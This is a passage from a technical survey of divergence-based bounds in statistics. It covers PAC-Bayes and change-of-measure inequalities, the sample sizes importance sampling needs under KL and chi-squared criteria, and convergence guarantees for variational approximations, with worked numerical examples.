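Ohnishi and Honorio also apply these inequalities to simulation. Suppose an analyst wants the average of φ under Q but can only draw from P, and averages φ over N draws without weighting them. The error has two parts. One is the sampling error around $E_P[\varphi]$, and the other is the bias $E_Q[\varphi] - E_P[\varphi]$, which a change-of-measure inequality limits. They assume that φ changes by at most L per unit of distance and that P is strongly log-concave with parameter γ, which means that its log-density curves downwards at least as much as that of a normal distribution with variance 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

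$$\Big|E_Q[\varphi] - \tfrac1N\sum_i\varphi(\theta_i)\Big| \le \sqrt{\frac{4L^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N\gamma}} + \sqrt{\chi^2(Q\|P)\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\varphi)}.$$

Their 2020 text omits the first square root. Without it, for 10,000 draws from N(0, 1) and φ(θ) = θ, the term would be 0.0015 at δ = 0.05, far less than the standard error of 0.01. The correct term is 0.038.

More draws shrink only the first term. In the running example, the unweighted average converges to the prior mean of 0, and the interval never becomes narrower than ±2.22. The method is useful only when P is very close to Q. For example, a chi-squared divergence of 0.0001 limits the bias to 1% of the standard deviation of φ. The analyst also needs an upper limit on the divergence, which may be hard to obtain if Q is intractable.

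Their KL version bounds the bias by KL(Q‖P) itself, which is also wrong. If P is N(0, 1), Q is N(1, 1) and φ(θ) = θ, the bias is 1 but the divergence is only 0.5. The sub-Gaussian inequality gives the correct bound, L√(2KL/γ), which is exactly 1 here.

### Reducing both distributions to one event

Often the analyst needs only the probability of one event, such as a large generalisation gap. The data-processing argument that Liu and colleagues apply to the KL divergence, which reduces θ to whether it lies in the event E, works for every f-divergence:

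$$P(E)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(E)}{P(E)}\right) + (1-P(E))\,f\!\left(\frac{1-Q(E)}{1-P(E)}\right) \le D_f(Q\|P).$$

This also follows directly from the convexity of f. The average of w over E is Q(E)/P(E), so the average of f(w) over E is at least f(Q(E)/P(E)). The same argument applies outside E. Equality holds when w is constant on E and constant outside it, so no bound that uses only P(E) and this divergence can be tighter.

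For the chi-squared divergence, the left side is (Q(E) − P(E))²/(P(E)(1 − P(E))), which gives the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality for an indicator function. The table shows the limit on the posterior probability of an event with prior probability e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), calculated from the divergences in the running example.

| Divergence used | Upper limit on the posterior probability |
|---|---|
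| KL | 0.215 |
| Chi-squared | 0.015 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.0023 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.00038 |

The last limit is essentially exact, because an event near θ = 1.04, where the density ratio peaks, has this posterior probability. Liu and colleagues apply the method to nine f-divergences and report that the resulting bounds are all at least as tight as the best earlier ones. Picard-Weibel and Guedj's inequality gives the same limit for an event if one optimises its parameters, but the data-processing argument needs no optimisation.

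One of the nine, the hockey-stick divergence, gives a new inequality. It averages only the part of the density ratio above a threshold γ:

$$Q(E) \le \gamma P(E) + E_P\big[\max(w-\gamma,0)\big].$$

An older inequality from information theory has Q(w > γ) as its last term. In the example with γ = 8, that term is 0.25, the posterior probability of the region where the density ratio exceeds 8. The last term of the new inequality is about 0.009, because it also depends on how far the ratio exceeds 8, and the ratio never rises above 8.42.

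This divergence also suits approximate differential privacy, which allows a procedure to exceed the factor $e^\varepsilon$ with a small probability. A procedure could therefore publish the entire data set on rare occasions, which can make chi-squared and the higher Rényi divergences infinite but adds little to the hockey-stick divergence.

### Maximal leakage and α-mutual information

The event inequality can also bound the generalisation gap of a single posterior draw. As in Xu and Raginsky's proof, the target is the joint distribution of the data S and the parameter θ, and the reference is the product of their marginals. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ², the event that the gap is at least η has probability at most $2e^{-n\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ under the reference.

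Amedeo Esposito, Michael Gastpar and Ibrahim Issa used this approach in 2021 with maximal leakage, written 𝓛. To define it, let M(θ) be the largest density ratio, over all data sets, between the distribution of the data given θ and their unconditional distribution. Then 𝓛 is the logarithm of the average of M(θ). It also has an operational meaning: $e^{\mathcal L}$ is the largest factor by which seeing θ can improve someone's chance of guessing a feature of the data. For each θ, conditioning on θ multiplies the probability of a large gap by at most M(θ), and averaging over θ gives

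$$\Pr(|\text{gap}| \ge \eta) \le 2\exp\!\left(\mathcal L - \frac{n\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a loss between 0 and 1 and a leakage of 5 nats, about 435 observations are enough to keep the gap below 0.1 with probability 0.95. The guarantee based on 5 nats of mutual information required about 20,700.

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be infinite when mutual information is small. In the running example, the posterior mean can take any value, so every θ has the posterior's peak density under some data set, and 𝓛 is infinite. If the analyst first clips the sample mean to lie between −2 and 2, 𝓛 is at most 2.16 nats, whatever the distribution of the data. The margin for 24 observations is then 0.35 at δ = 0.05.

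Sibson's α-mutual information, written I_α, lies between the two measures. It is the smallest Rényi divergence of order α between the joint distribution and any product of the data distribution with a distribution over θ. It equals mutual information as α tends to 1 and maximal leakage as α goes to infinity. The corresponding margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\left(I_\alpha + \ln 2 + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac1\delta\right)}.$$

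In the running example without clipping, I_α is ½ ln(1 + 0.96α). It rises slowly with α, while the factor in front of ln(1/δ) falls towards 1.

| Order α | I_α (nats) | Margin at n = 24, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mutual information, Xu and Raginsky's bound) | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| infinite | infinite | infinite |

A parameter fixed in advance would have a margin of 0.28. However, computing I_α exactly requires the distribution of the data, whereas computing the limit on leakage after clipping does not.

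The chi-squared divergence can give a tighter limit than leakage when the information is about something rare. Liu and colleagues consider a value that equals 0 except with probability 0.001 and is published with added noise. In their normal example, the published number could reveal a good deal about the rare value, so $e^{\mathcal L}$ is 1.20, but the chi-squared divergence is only about 0.0003. If an event has probability 0.05 under independence, its actual probability is at most 0.054 by the chi-squared limit and 0.060 by the leakage limit. By the same calculation, leakage gives the tighter limit for events with probability below about 0.007 under independence.

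### Costs that can be smaller than KL

All the replacements for KL in PAC-Bayes bounds so far grow faster than KL does when density ratios are large. In 2024 Ilja Kuzborskij and colleagues went the other way, in work on what they called better-than-KL PAC-Bayes bounds. For bounded losses, they replaced the square root of the KL divergence with a cost of the form

$$\Gamma_c = E_P\Big[|w-1|\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1+c^2(w-1)^2\big)}\Big],$$

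where c grows with the required confidence. Up to constants and logarithms of c, this is at most the square root of total variation times KL. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the cost is never much larger than √KL and can be far smaller. They obtained their bounds from the analysis of betting algorithms.

An elementary argument gives a bound of the same type. The average gap under Q is the average gap under P plus the average of (w − 1)(R − r) under P. Hoeffding's inequality limits the first part. For the second, let g = √(2n)|R − r| and compare g at each θ with the square root in Γ_c:

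1. If g is no larger than the square root, |w − 1|g is at most the quantity inside the average in Γ_c.
2. If g is larger, then $e^{g^2} > c^2(w-1)^2$, so |w − 1|g is at most $g\,e^{g^2/2}/c$.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the average of $g\,e^{g^2/2}$ over data sets is at most 5.02 for every θ. Markov's inequality then limits its prior average. Allowing each part a failure probability of δ/2 gives, for every Q at once,

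$$\big|E_Q[R-r]\big| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}\left\{\Gamma_c + \sqrt{\ln\frac4\delta} + \frac{10.1}{c\,\delta}\right\}.$$

The gain is largest for posteriors that stay close to the prior except for a small fraction of their mass. Suppose Q puts 1% of its mass on a region with prior probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and spreads the rest like the prior. Its KL divergence is 9.9 nats, and with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the square-root form gives a margin of 0.092. With c = 2,000, Γ_c is 0.47 and the new margin is 0.060. In the running example, where the posterior's total variation from the prior is 0.77, the KL margin of 0.066 is still smaller than the margin of about 0.18 from the elementary bound.

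## How many samples importance sampling needs, from 2015

The choice of divergence also affects how many draws a posterior average seems to need in Monte Carlo integration. In 2015 one group of researchers based the number on the second moment of the importance weights, 1 + χ², and another based it on the exponential of the KL divergence. In the running example these are close, at 5.95 and 5.10, but with many parameters they can differ by a factor of millions.

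### The second moment of the weights

Agapiou and colleagues treat importance sampling as a way to approximate a whole distribution. An analyst will use weighted posterior draws for intervals, quantiles and forecasts, so the paper's bound on the mean squared error covers all functions with values between −1 and 1. With N draws, the bound is 4(1 + χ²)/N, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 requires at most 400(1 + χ²) draws, or about 2,400 in the running example.

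The bound does not depend on which of these functions the analyst wants to average. It excludes unbounded functions such as θ, so it does not cover the posterior mean.

### The exponential of the KL divergence

In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) observe that if the log density ratio ln w is nearly constant under the target Q, almost all of Q's mass lies where w is close to $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. This region has probability about $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ under P, so it takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws from P to land in it once.

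Their theorem makes this precise for the plain estimator, $I_N(f) = \frac1N\sum_i f(\theta_i)\,w(\theta_i)$. If N = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

$$E\,\big|I_N(f)-Q(f)\big| \le \sqrt{E_Q[f^2]}\,\Big\{e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{Q(\ln w > \mathrm{KL}+t/2)}\Big\}.$$

In the other direction, let f be the constant function 1, so that I_N(1) is the average weight and should be close to 1. If N = exp(KL − t), then for any c between 0 and 1

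$$\Pr\big(I_N(1)\ge c\big) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{Q(\ln w \le \mathrm{KL}-t/2)}{c}.$$

Both proofs cut off the large weights. For the upper bound, the cut-off is a = exp(KL + t/2).

1. Set f to zero wherever w exceeds a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this changes the true average, and the estimate on average, by at most $\sqrt{E_Q[f^2]\,Q(w>a)}$ each.
2. The remaining weights are at most a, so the variance of the truncated estimate is at most $\frac1N E_P[w^2f^2] \le \frac aN E_Q[f^2]$. Since a/N = e^(−t/2), its square root gives the term e^(−t/4).

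The lower bound uses the cut-off a = exp(KL − t/2). The weights have mean 1 under P, so by Markov's inequality a single weight exceeds a with probability at most 1/a, and the probability that any of the N weights does is at most N/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the estimate contains only contributions from the region where w ≤ a. The expected total of these contributions is Q(w ≤ a), which is small if ln w concentrates around its mean.

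Too few draws therefore usually give an estimate that is too low. This matters for model comparison, since the average likelihood over N prior draws, the simplest estimate of the evidence, equals Z times I_N(1). Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for the self-normalised estimator, where the failure is more striking. If f is the indicator of the region where ln w ≤ KL − t/2, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1 with probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2), however small the region's true probability.

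Chatterjee and Diaconis's simplest example uses coin tosses. The target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and the proposal is the same count for a fair coin. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats per toss, and the logarithm of the second moment is 0.148 per toss. For 100 tosses, exp(KL) is about 3,700 and the second moment is about 2.8 million. The standard deviation of ln w, here 3.9 nats, grows only with the square root of the number of tosses. An analyst who uses the variance to plan the simulation may therefore ask for hundreds of times too many draws. They also suggest choosing proposals by minimising KL(Q‖P) instead of the variance.

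### Twenty parameters at once

Suppose a model has d independent parameters, each with the prior N(0, 1) and the posterior N(1, 0.04) of the running example. The KL divergence and the logarithm of the second moment both grow in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of ln w, which is 0.71 for one parameter, grows in proportion to √d.

| Parameters d | exp(KL) | Second moment | Gap between their logarithms | Standard deviation of ln w |
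|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 5.95 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁷⁷ | 15.4 | 7.1 |

At d = 20 the two answers differ by a factor of 22, which is about one standard deviation of ln w on a log scale, but the KL theorem does not locate the threshold that precisely. With t = 12, or 870 million draws, the average weight is below ½ with probability at least 0.91. In at least 99.7% of runs, the self-normalised estimator also assigns probability 1 to a region whose posterior probability is 0.043. The theorem guarantees an average error of at most 0.1, for functions between −1 and 1, only from about 1.7 × 10²⁰ draws.

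The chi-squared results give a narrower range. The bound of Agapiou and colleagues shows that 1.2 × 10¹⁸ draws are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1. Sanz-Alonso and Wang adapt the lower bound to the second moment by using the region where w exceeds some fraction of the second moment. With one-tenth as the fraction, this region has posterior probability 0.44, yet 10¹³ prior draws all miss it with probability at least 0.97. The number of draws needed therefore lies between 10¹³ and 1.2 × 10¹⁸, as do exp(KL) and the second moment.

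Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that their error bounds may not be tight, since they only wanted upper and lower limits that match on a logarithmic scale. The KL theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 with fewer draws than the chi-squared bound only when there are at least about 600 parameters, and at that size both require far more draws than any computer could make.

### Necessary sample sizes and the function that fails

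The sample size that importance sampling needs depends on the function being estimated. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives lower limits on the sample size for a whole family of divergences. The limits follow from the fact that N weights that add up to one cannot be arbitrarily far from equal weights. The divergence from equal weights is largest when one draw has all the weight, and this maximum is ln N for the KL divergence and N − 1 for the chi-squared divergence. If the sample reproduces the divergence between Q and P, that divergence cannot be much larger than the maximum, which puts a lower limit on N.

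If the analyst tolerates an average weight of up to 1.1 and an error of 1 nat in the estimated KL divergence, the number of draws N must be at least exp((KL − 1)/1.1)/1.1, which is 2.7 × 10¹² in the example with 20 parameters. Estimating the second moment to within 50% requires at least 1.3 × 10¹⁵ draws.

The second requirement is larger because the second moment is hard to estimate. It is the average of w under Q, and a few points with enormous ratios dominate it. An analyst who wants the posterior probability of an event does not need that average. Sanz-Alonso therefore regards a small mean squared error as sufficient but not necessary. The mean squared error can be infinite even if large errors almost never occur. The lower bound from total variation gives almost no information. Because total variation cannot exceed 1, the bound with tolerances of 0.1 is never more than 7 draws, however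 far apart the distributions are.

### Judging a sample by its own weights

The analyst rarely knows either divergence, since computing them requires the posterior averages that importance sampling is meant to supply. Analysts usually rely instead on the empirical variance, which estimates the estimator's variance from the same draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this can't work as a general test. For any tolerance ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every target, proposal and function with E_Q[f²] ≤ 1, although an accurate estimate can require arbitrarily many draws.

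The proof uses the fact that the weights average 1, so they cannot have much probability near every power of two. At some scale large weights are rare, and a sample of about that size will usually contain none. The estimated variance is then small even if the sample has missed most of the target. The theorem's upper limit on this sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so it is a proof of principle, but the coin example shows the failure with only 500 draws. Draws with at most 65 heads account for only 16% of the target's mass, and with probability 0.64, none of 500 draws from the fair coin has more than 65 heads. The average weight is then about 0.16 instead of 1, an error of 0.84, while the estimated standard error is typically below 0.1.

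The effective sample size is the most common diagnostic in practice. With W_i for the weights after dividing by their sum, it is $1/\sum_i W_i^2$. It equals N for equal weights and 1 if one draw has all the weight. For large N it is close to N/(1 + χ²), so 10,000 draws in the running example are worth about 1,680. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on KL for cases where the second moment is infinite,

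$$\frac{N}{\exp\big(\sum_i W_i\ln(N W_i)\big)},$$

which is close to N/exp(KL) for large N, or about 1,960 here. The sum in the exponent is an estimate of KL(Q‖P). Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that its average exceeds the true divergence by less than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, for every N and without any condition on the tails of the weights. Their numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be near 0.15. No such limit holds in the other direction, because the estimate never exceeds ln N. With 10,000 draws it is at most 9.2 nats, but the true divergence in the example with 20 parameters is 32.6. A consistently large estimate is therefore good evidence of a large divergence, while a small one does not show that the sample is adequate.

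Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a diagnostic based on the largest weight's share of the sum of all weights, averaged over many repeated samples of size N. The analyst accepts N if this share is below, say, 0.01. The diagnostic does not estimate any average under the target. It relies on the fact that when N is below exp(KL), the largest weights typically dominate the sum, so the share does not shrink. In the coin example, the share correctly showed that small samples were inadequate, whereas the estimated standard error was misleading and unstable. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of the criterion for a class of models from statistical physics, provided the system has no abrupt phase transition between the proposal and the target.

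The paper also gives a case in which this diagnostic fails. Let P be uniform on a million points, and let the target Q give just over half its mass to one of them and spread the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 draws from P misses the special point with probability 0.999. All the weights are then equal, so the largest share is 0.001 and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the sample misses half the target's mass. Here exp(KL) is only 500, yet 500 draws would almost certainly miss the special point. The KL theorem is not useful in this case because ln w does not concentrate. It is −0.7 on half of the target's mass and 13.1 on the other half. Pareto smoothing, which fits a curve to the largest weights, is another diagnostic, but no method can detect a region that the sample never reached.

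### Less noise and more parameters

Sanz-Alonso and Wang study what makes the second moment large using normal models, for which it has a formula. The data are k linear measurements of the parameters, with noise of standard deviation proportional to γ. As γ falls to zero, the second moment grows like γ^(−k). In simulations with five parameters and five measurements, they recorded the largest normalised weight in 400 runs for each setting. As the noise fell, a single weight dominated more often with N = γ^(−4) samples and less often with N = γ^(−6). Widening the prior has the same effect as reducing the noise, because only the ratio of the two matters.

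The running example amounts to one measurement, the sample mean, with noise variance 1/24. If the posterior mean stays at 1, increasing the number of observations from 24 to 2,400 reduces γ tenfold and raises the second moment from 5.95 to 57. As γ shrinks, exp(KL) grows at the same rate as the second moment. The second moment is larger by a factor of only √(e/2) ≈ 1.17 for each measurement, so using one instead of the other makes little difference here.

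They also prove a sharp transition. If N grows faster than the second moment, by any fixed power, the worst error over bounded functions goes to zero. If it grows more slowly, some bounded function has an error above a fixed constant with probability tending to one. The proof requires the variance of w under Q to stay below the square of its mean. The ratio of the variance to that square is 0.155 in the running example and 1.155^d − 1 for d independent copies, which exceeds 1 once d reaches five. The condition holds for small noise but can fail as the number of parameters grows. In that case only the logarithm of w concentrates, and exp(KL) is the better guide to the sample size needed.

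The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose each parameter has its own measurement, and let λ_i be the prior variance of the i-th parameter divided by its noise variance. The second moment, averaged over data sets that the model generates, is the product of the factors 1 + λ_i. If the λ_i are all equal, this product grows exponentially with the number of parameters. But if λ_i = 1/i², it is at most 3.68 even for infinitely many parameters, because the data contain little information about most of them. Agapiou and colleagues call the sum of the λ_i an intrinsic dimension. In these models, the sum is finite exactly when the posterior has a density with respect to the prior for almost every data set, and the second moment is then finite too.

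A better proposal can remove the dependence on the noise. In particle filtering, which tracks a moving quantity from noisy measurements, the standard proposal moves each draw forward without using the new measurement, while the so-called optimal proposal uses it. Suppose the initial state and the random step both have variance 1, and the measurement error has standard deviation 0.01. For a typical measurement, the second moment is about 165 with the standard proposal and 1.6 with the optimal one. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that the optimal proposal always has the smaller second moment in linear normal models of this kind.

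### Averaging over the data

The bounds above treat the observed data as fixed. González and colleagues draw the data from the model and study the error averaged over data sets and Monte Carlo draws. Let K be the average of 1 + χ²(posterior‖prior) over data sets. They prove that the root-mean-square error falls as 1/√N for all bounded functions if and only if K is finite. Averaging the bound of Agapiou and colleagues over data sets gives a mean squared error of at most 4K/N.

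For linear normal models, K is again the product of factors 1 + λ_i, with at most one factor per measurement, however many parameters there are. If a single sensor records the sum of d parameters, each with prior variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1, then K = 1 + d, and 1,000 parameters require about 400,000 draws for an error of 0.1. With k measurements, K can grow like a polynomial in d whose degree is proportional to k, so the number of draws needed is still exponential in the number of measurements. The earlier example with 20 parameters has 20 measurements with λ = 24 each, so K is 25²⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷.

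The contrast with the fixed-data results is smaller than González and colleagues suggest. They state that, for fixed data, the second moment is at least of order $e^{\tau/2}$, where τ is the sum of the λ_i. But the formula for the second moment contains ½ ln(1 + λ_i), which is smaller than λ_i/2, so the second moment is at most of that order. For the sensor with 1,000 parameters, it is about 37 for typical data, not $e^{500}$.

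Their results for nonlinear models are new in a stronger sense. Suppose each observation is a function of the parameters plus noise, and the function's values never exceed M in size, as for a sensor with a limited range. If an observation lies at distance r from its prediction under the true parameters, it is at most r + 2M from the prediction under any others. The evidence is therefore at least the noise density at distance r + 2M, and this reduces K to a one-dimensional integral. For a single measurement with standard Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, the integral gives

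$$K \le 1 + \frac{4M}{\pi} + 2M^2.$$

With M = 10, the bound is 214 for any number of parameters. If M grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as it does when a sensor adds up many saturating signals, the bound grows only polynomially. For normal noise, the same argument gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters if M is fixed, but that grows very fast with M.

The guarantee holds on average over data sets, so some data sets may need many more samples. By Markov's inequality, the second moment exceeds 20K for at most one data set in twenty. The guarantee also assumes that the prior and the model generated the data, so an analyst with a misspecified model may encounter such data sets more often.

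### Rare events and infinite variance

An estimate of a rare event's probability has to be accurate relative to the true value, because an absolute error of 0.01 is useless. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the threshold is again an exponential of a KL divergence, with the original distribution conditioned on the event as the target. For example, the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so simulating the fair coin would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ draws to see the event once. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the divergence is 1.65 nats and its exponential is about 5. Chatterjee and Diaconis print much larger figures for this example because they have the wrong sign on an exponent in Stirling's formula.

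*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL and variance calculations for events that become rarer as the noise in a system shrinks. The classical proposal shifts the noise distribution so that it is centred on the most likely point of the event. As the noise variance ε goes to zero, both calculations give a sample size that grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$. The variance calculation gives the number of draws at which the standard error equals the probability itself. For events with a flat boundary, the KL sample size is 2/e ≈ 0.74 times that number. For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, and with the proposal N(10, 1) the KL calculation gives about 9 draws and the variance calculation about 12. The paper also gives a proposal that follows the curvature of the boundary, for which the number of draws needed stays bounded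 as the noise shrinks.

The calculations can also disagree completely. In another example from Li and colleagues, the target is N(0, 1) conditioned on exceeding a threshold, and the proposal is N(0, ½), whose tails are too light. The variance of the weights is infinite for every threshold, so a bound based on the second moment gives no finite sample size. The KL divergence is finite. For a threshold of 2 it is 6.3 nats, so exp(KL) is about 550 draws. The proposal is still a bad one, since exp(KL) is only 44 draws when sampling directly from N(0, 1).

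The KL theorem guarantees a small error in this example, but Li and colleagues point out that the bound falls only like $N^{-1/4}$, because the term $e^{-t/4}$ equals $(N/e^{\mathrm{KL}})^{-1/4}$ when $N = \exp(\mathrm{KL} + t)$. Halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many draws, compared with four at the usual Monte Carlo rate. The slow rate comes from the proof. In this example the probability that a weight exceeds $u$ falls slightly faster than $1/u^2$, the borderline for a finite variance, so the actual error falls almost as fast as $N^{-1/2}$. The exact number of draws needed depends on the tail of the weights, which a single average such as the KL divergence or the second moment cannot fully describe.

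## Guarantees for variational approximations, from 2016

When importance sampling would need more draws than a computer can make, the usual alternative is to replace the posterior Q with V̂, the member V of a convenient family 𝓕 that minimises KL(V‖Q). An analyst may want to know whether parameter values drawn from V̂ predict new data about as well as draws from Q would. An analyst who reports means and error bars also needs V̂ to be close to Q.

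These questions can have different answers. In the earlier example of two normal parameters with correlation 0.9, the best approximation with independent coordinates has variances 0.19 times the correct ones, and KL(V̂‖Q) is 0.83 nats. More data shrink both distributions at the same rate, so the divergence is 0.83 nats at every n. Their predictions still become indistinguishable, because both distributions concentrate on the same parameter value.

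### Restricting a PAC-Bayes bound to a family

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every distribution over the parameter at once, so it holds for the members of 𝓕. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2016), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, used this to study approximations of the Gibbs posterior Q_β, which is usually too slow to sample from when the data set is large. With r(θ) for the average loss on the data, the identity behind the variational formula gives

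$$n\beta\,E_V[r] + \mathrm{KL}(V\|P) = -\ln E_P\big[e^{-n\beta r}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(V\|Q_\beta).$$

The left side is the part of Catoni's linear bound that depends on V, so the member of 𝓕 closest to the Gibbs posterior also has the smallest bound. Restricting the search to 𝓕 raises that bound by exactly KL(V̂‖Q_β)/(n(1 − e^{−β})). For the correlated pair with n = 1,000 and β = 0.4, the increase is 0.0025, so the guarantee on the loss hardly changes even though the variances are wrong by a factor of five. With 100 independent pairs of this kind, the increase is 0.25, which is serious for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

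The oracle inequality for the Gibbs posterior also holds for V̂, with the infimum over 𝓕 instead of all distributions. The bound is good if 𝓕 contains one distribution that predicts well and is not too far from the prior. Alquier and colleagues also give versions computable from the data, and they recommend variational approximation as the default method for Gibbs posteriors.

*On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* shows that a convex solver can find an approximation in polynomial time if the loss is convex in θ. For a normal family, a draw from V can be written as m + Cξ, where ξ is standard normal. The draw is linear in m and C, so the average loss is convex in them. The KL divergence from a normal prior is also convex in m and C if C is triangular with a positive diagonal. The paper applies its results to classification, ranking and matrix completion.

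### Two conditions on the family

Those results are for bounded losses, which excludes most log-likelihoods. Alquier and Ridgway start instead from the bound for tempered posteriors. Let r(θ) now be the average log-likelihood ratio of the true parameter θ₀ against θ, and let V̂ approximate the tempered posterior with power η < 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$E_{\hat V}\big[D_\eta(p_\theta\|p_{\theta_0})\big] \le \inf_{V\in\mathcal F}\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left\{\eta\,E_V[r] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(V\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right\}.$$

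To turn this into a rate of convergence, they ask for a number ε_n and a member V_n of the family that meets two conditions:

1. V_n fits well: the averages under V_n of KL(p_θ₀‖p_θ) and of the expected squared log-likelihood ratio are both at most ε_n.
2. V_n is affordable: KL(V_n‖P) is at most nε_n.

The first condition limits the mean of $E_{V_n}[r]$ over data sets to ε_n and its variance to ε_n/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, it exceeds ε_n by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon_n/(n\tau)}$ with probability at most τ. So with probability at least 1 − δ − τ,

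$$E_{\hat V}\big[D_\eta(p_\theta\|p_{\theta_0})\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\eta}\left\{(1+\eta)\,\varepsilon_n + \eta\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_n}{n\tau}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right\}.$$

The conditions conflict because V_n must concentrate near θ₀ to fit well, which increases its divergence from the prior. When 𝓕 contains all distributions, V_n can be the prior restricted to a neighbourhood of θ₀. The second condition then requires the neighbourhood to have prior probability at least $e^{-n\varepsilon_n}$, a standard assumption in the theory of exact posteriors. The restricted prior is not normal, so a different V_n is needed when 𝓕 is a normal family.

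Consider logistic regression with d coefficients, covariate vectors of length 1 and the prior N(0, 1) for each coefficient. The log-likelihood of one observation changes by at most the distance between two parameter vectors. Let V_n be normal around θ₀ with standard deviation 1/(n√d) in each coordinate. Its average distance from θ₀ is at most 1/n, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(V_n\|P) = \frac d2\ln(n^2 d) + \frac{\|\theta_0\|^2-d}{2} + \frac{1}{2n^2}.$$

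For ten coefficients, all truly equal to 1, this is 80.6 nats at n = 1,000 and 126.6 nats at n = 100,000. At η = ½, the Rényi divergence, averaged over data sets, is then at most 0.16 and 0.0025 respectively. In general the bound falls like (d/n) ln(nd), the usual parametric rate up to the logarithmic factor.

This kind of guarantee does not ensure that the approximation's intervals are wide enough. In the example, at n = 1,000, V_n has standard deviation 0.0003, while the tempered posterior's is about 0.3 or more if the covariates point evenly in all directions. A family containing only normals as narrow as V_n would satisfy both conditions and get the same bound, but its intervals would be hundreds of times too narrow.

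Alquier and Ridgway also apply the theorem to larger problems. For a matrix with m rows, p columns and rank k, observed at n random entries with noise, the error is of order k(m + p) ln(nmp)/n. This result was the first proof of consistency for the variational approximation with normal priors that practitioners were already using on film ratings. In a regression on sines and cosines, they treat model selection as a variational approximation in which each distribution in the family puts all its mass on one model.

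Most of these theorems concern the exact minimiser V̂, which an optimiser may not reach. Alquier and Ridgway also show that if the objective is convex, stopping stochastic gradient descent after T steps adds to the bound a term that falls like 1/√T.

### Ordinary posteriors

The factor 1/(1 − η) makes these bounds useless for the ordinary posterior, where η = 1. Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, avoid it by using the variational inequality a second time, with V̂ as the target and the exact posterior as the reference. Let ℓ(θ) measure how far the model's distribution for all n observations is from the truth. For any a > 0,

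$$E_{\hat V}[\ell] \le \frac1a\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(\hat V\|Q) + \ln E_Q\big[e^{a\ell}\big]\Big\}.$$

The last term involves only the exact posterior. Zhang and Gao bound it by almost the same conditions as the classical theory: statistical tests can separate the truth from distant parameters, the prior puts little mass where the tests fail, and it puts enough mass near the truth. They measure "near" by a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which is stricter than the usual KL divergence, because the exponential average must be finite. The average error per observation is then at most a constant times

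$$\varepsilon_n^2 + \frac1n\inf_{V\in\mathcal F}E_{\text{data}}\,\mathrm{KL}(V\|Q),$$

where ε_n² is the rate of the exact posterior. The second term is the price of the approximation. For the correlated pair it is 0.83/n, the same order as the exact posterior's error, so the approximation affects only the constant.

The extra error from the variational approximation is hard to compute directly, but Alquier and Ridgway's two conditions also bound it. If the prior has independent coordinates, there is a simpler test for mean-field approximations, which also have independent coordinates. The prior only needs to give enough probability to a box-shaped region near the truth, because the prior restricted to a box still has independent coordinates and so belongs to the mean-field family.

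*Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions* also stresses that the sum is only an upper bound. In some of its examples, the restricted family rules out bad parameters and the approximation converges faster than the exact posterior. For models with a hidden variable for every observation, *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) derives upper bounds on KL(V̂‖Q)/n. A small ratio is enough for the rate, even if the total divergence grows with n.

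### When the model is wrong

Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that when no parameter value gives the true distribution and the number of parameters is fixed, V̂ concentrates on the same pseudo-true parameter θ* as the exact posterior. A distribution concentrated on one point has independent coordinates, so in the limit the exact posterior belongs to the mean-field family.

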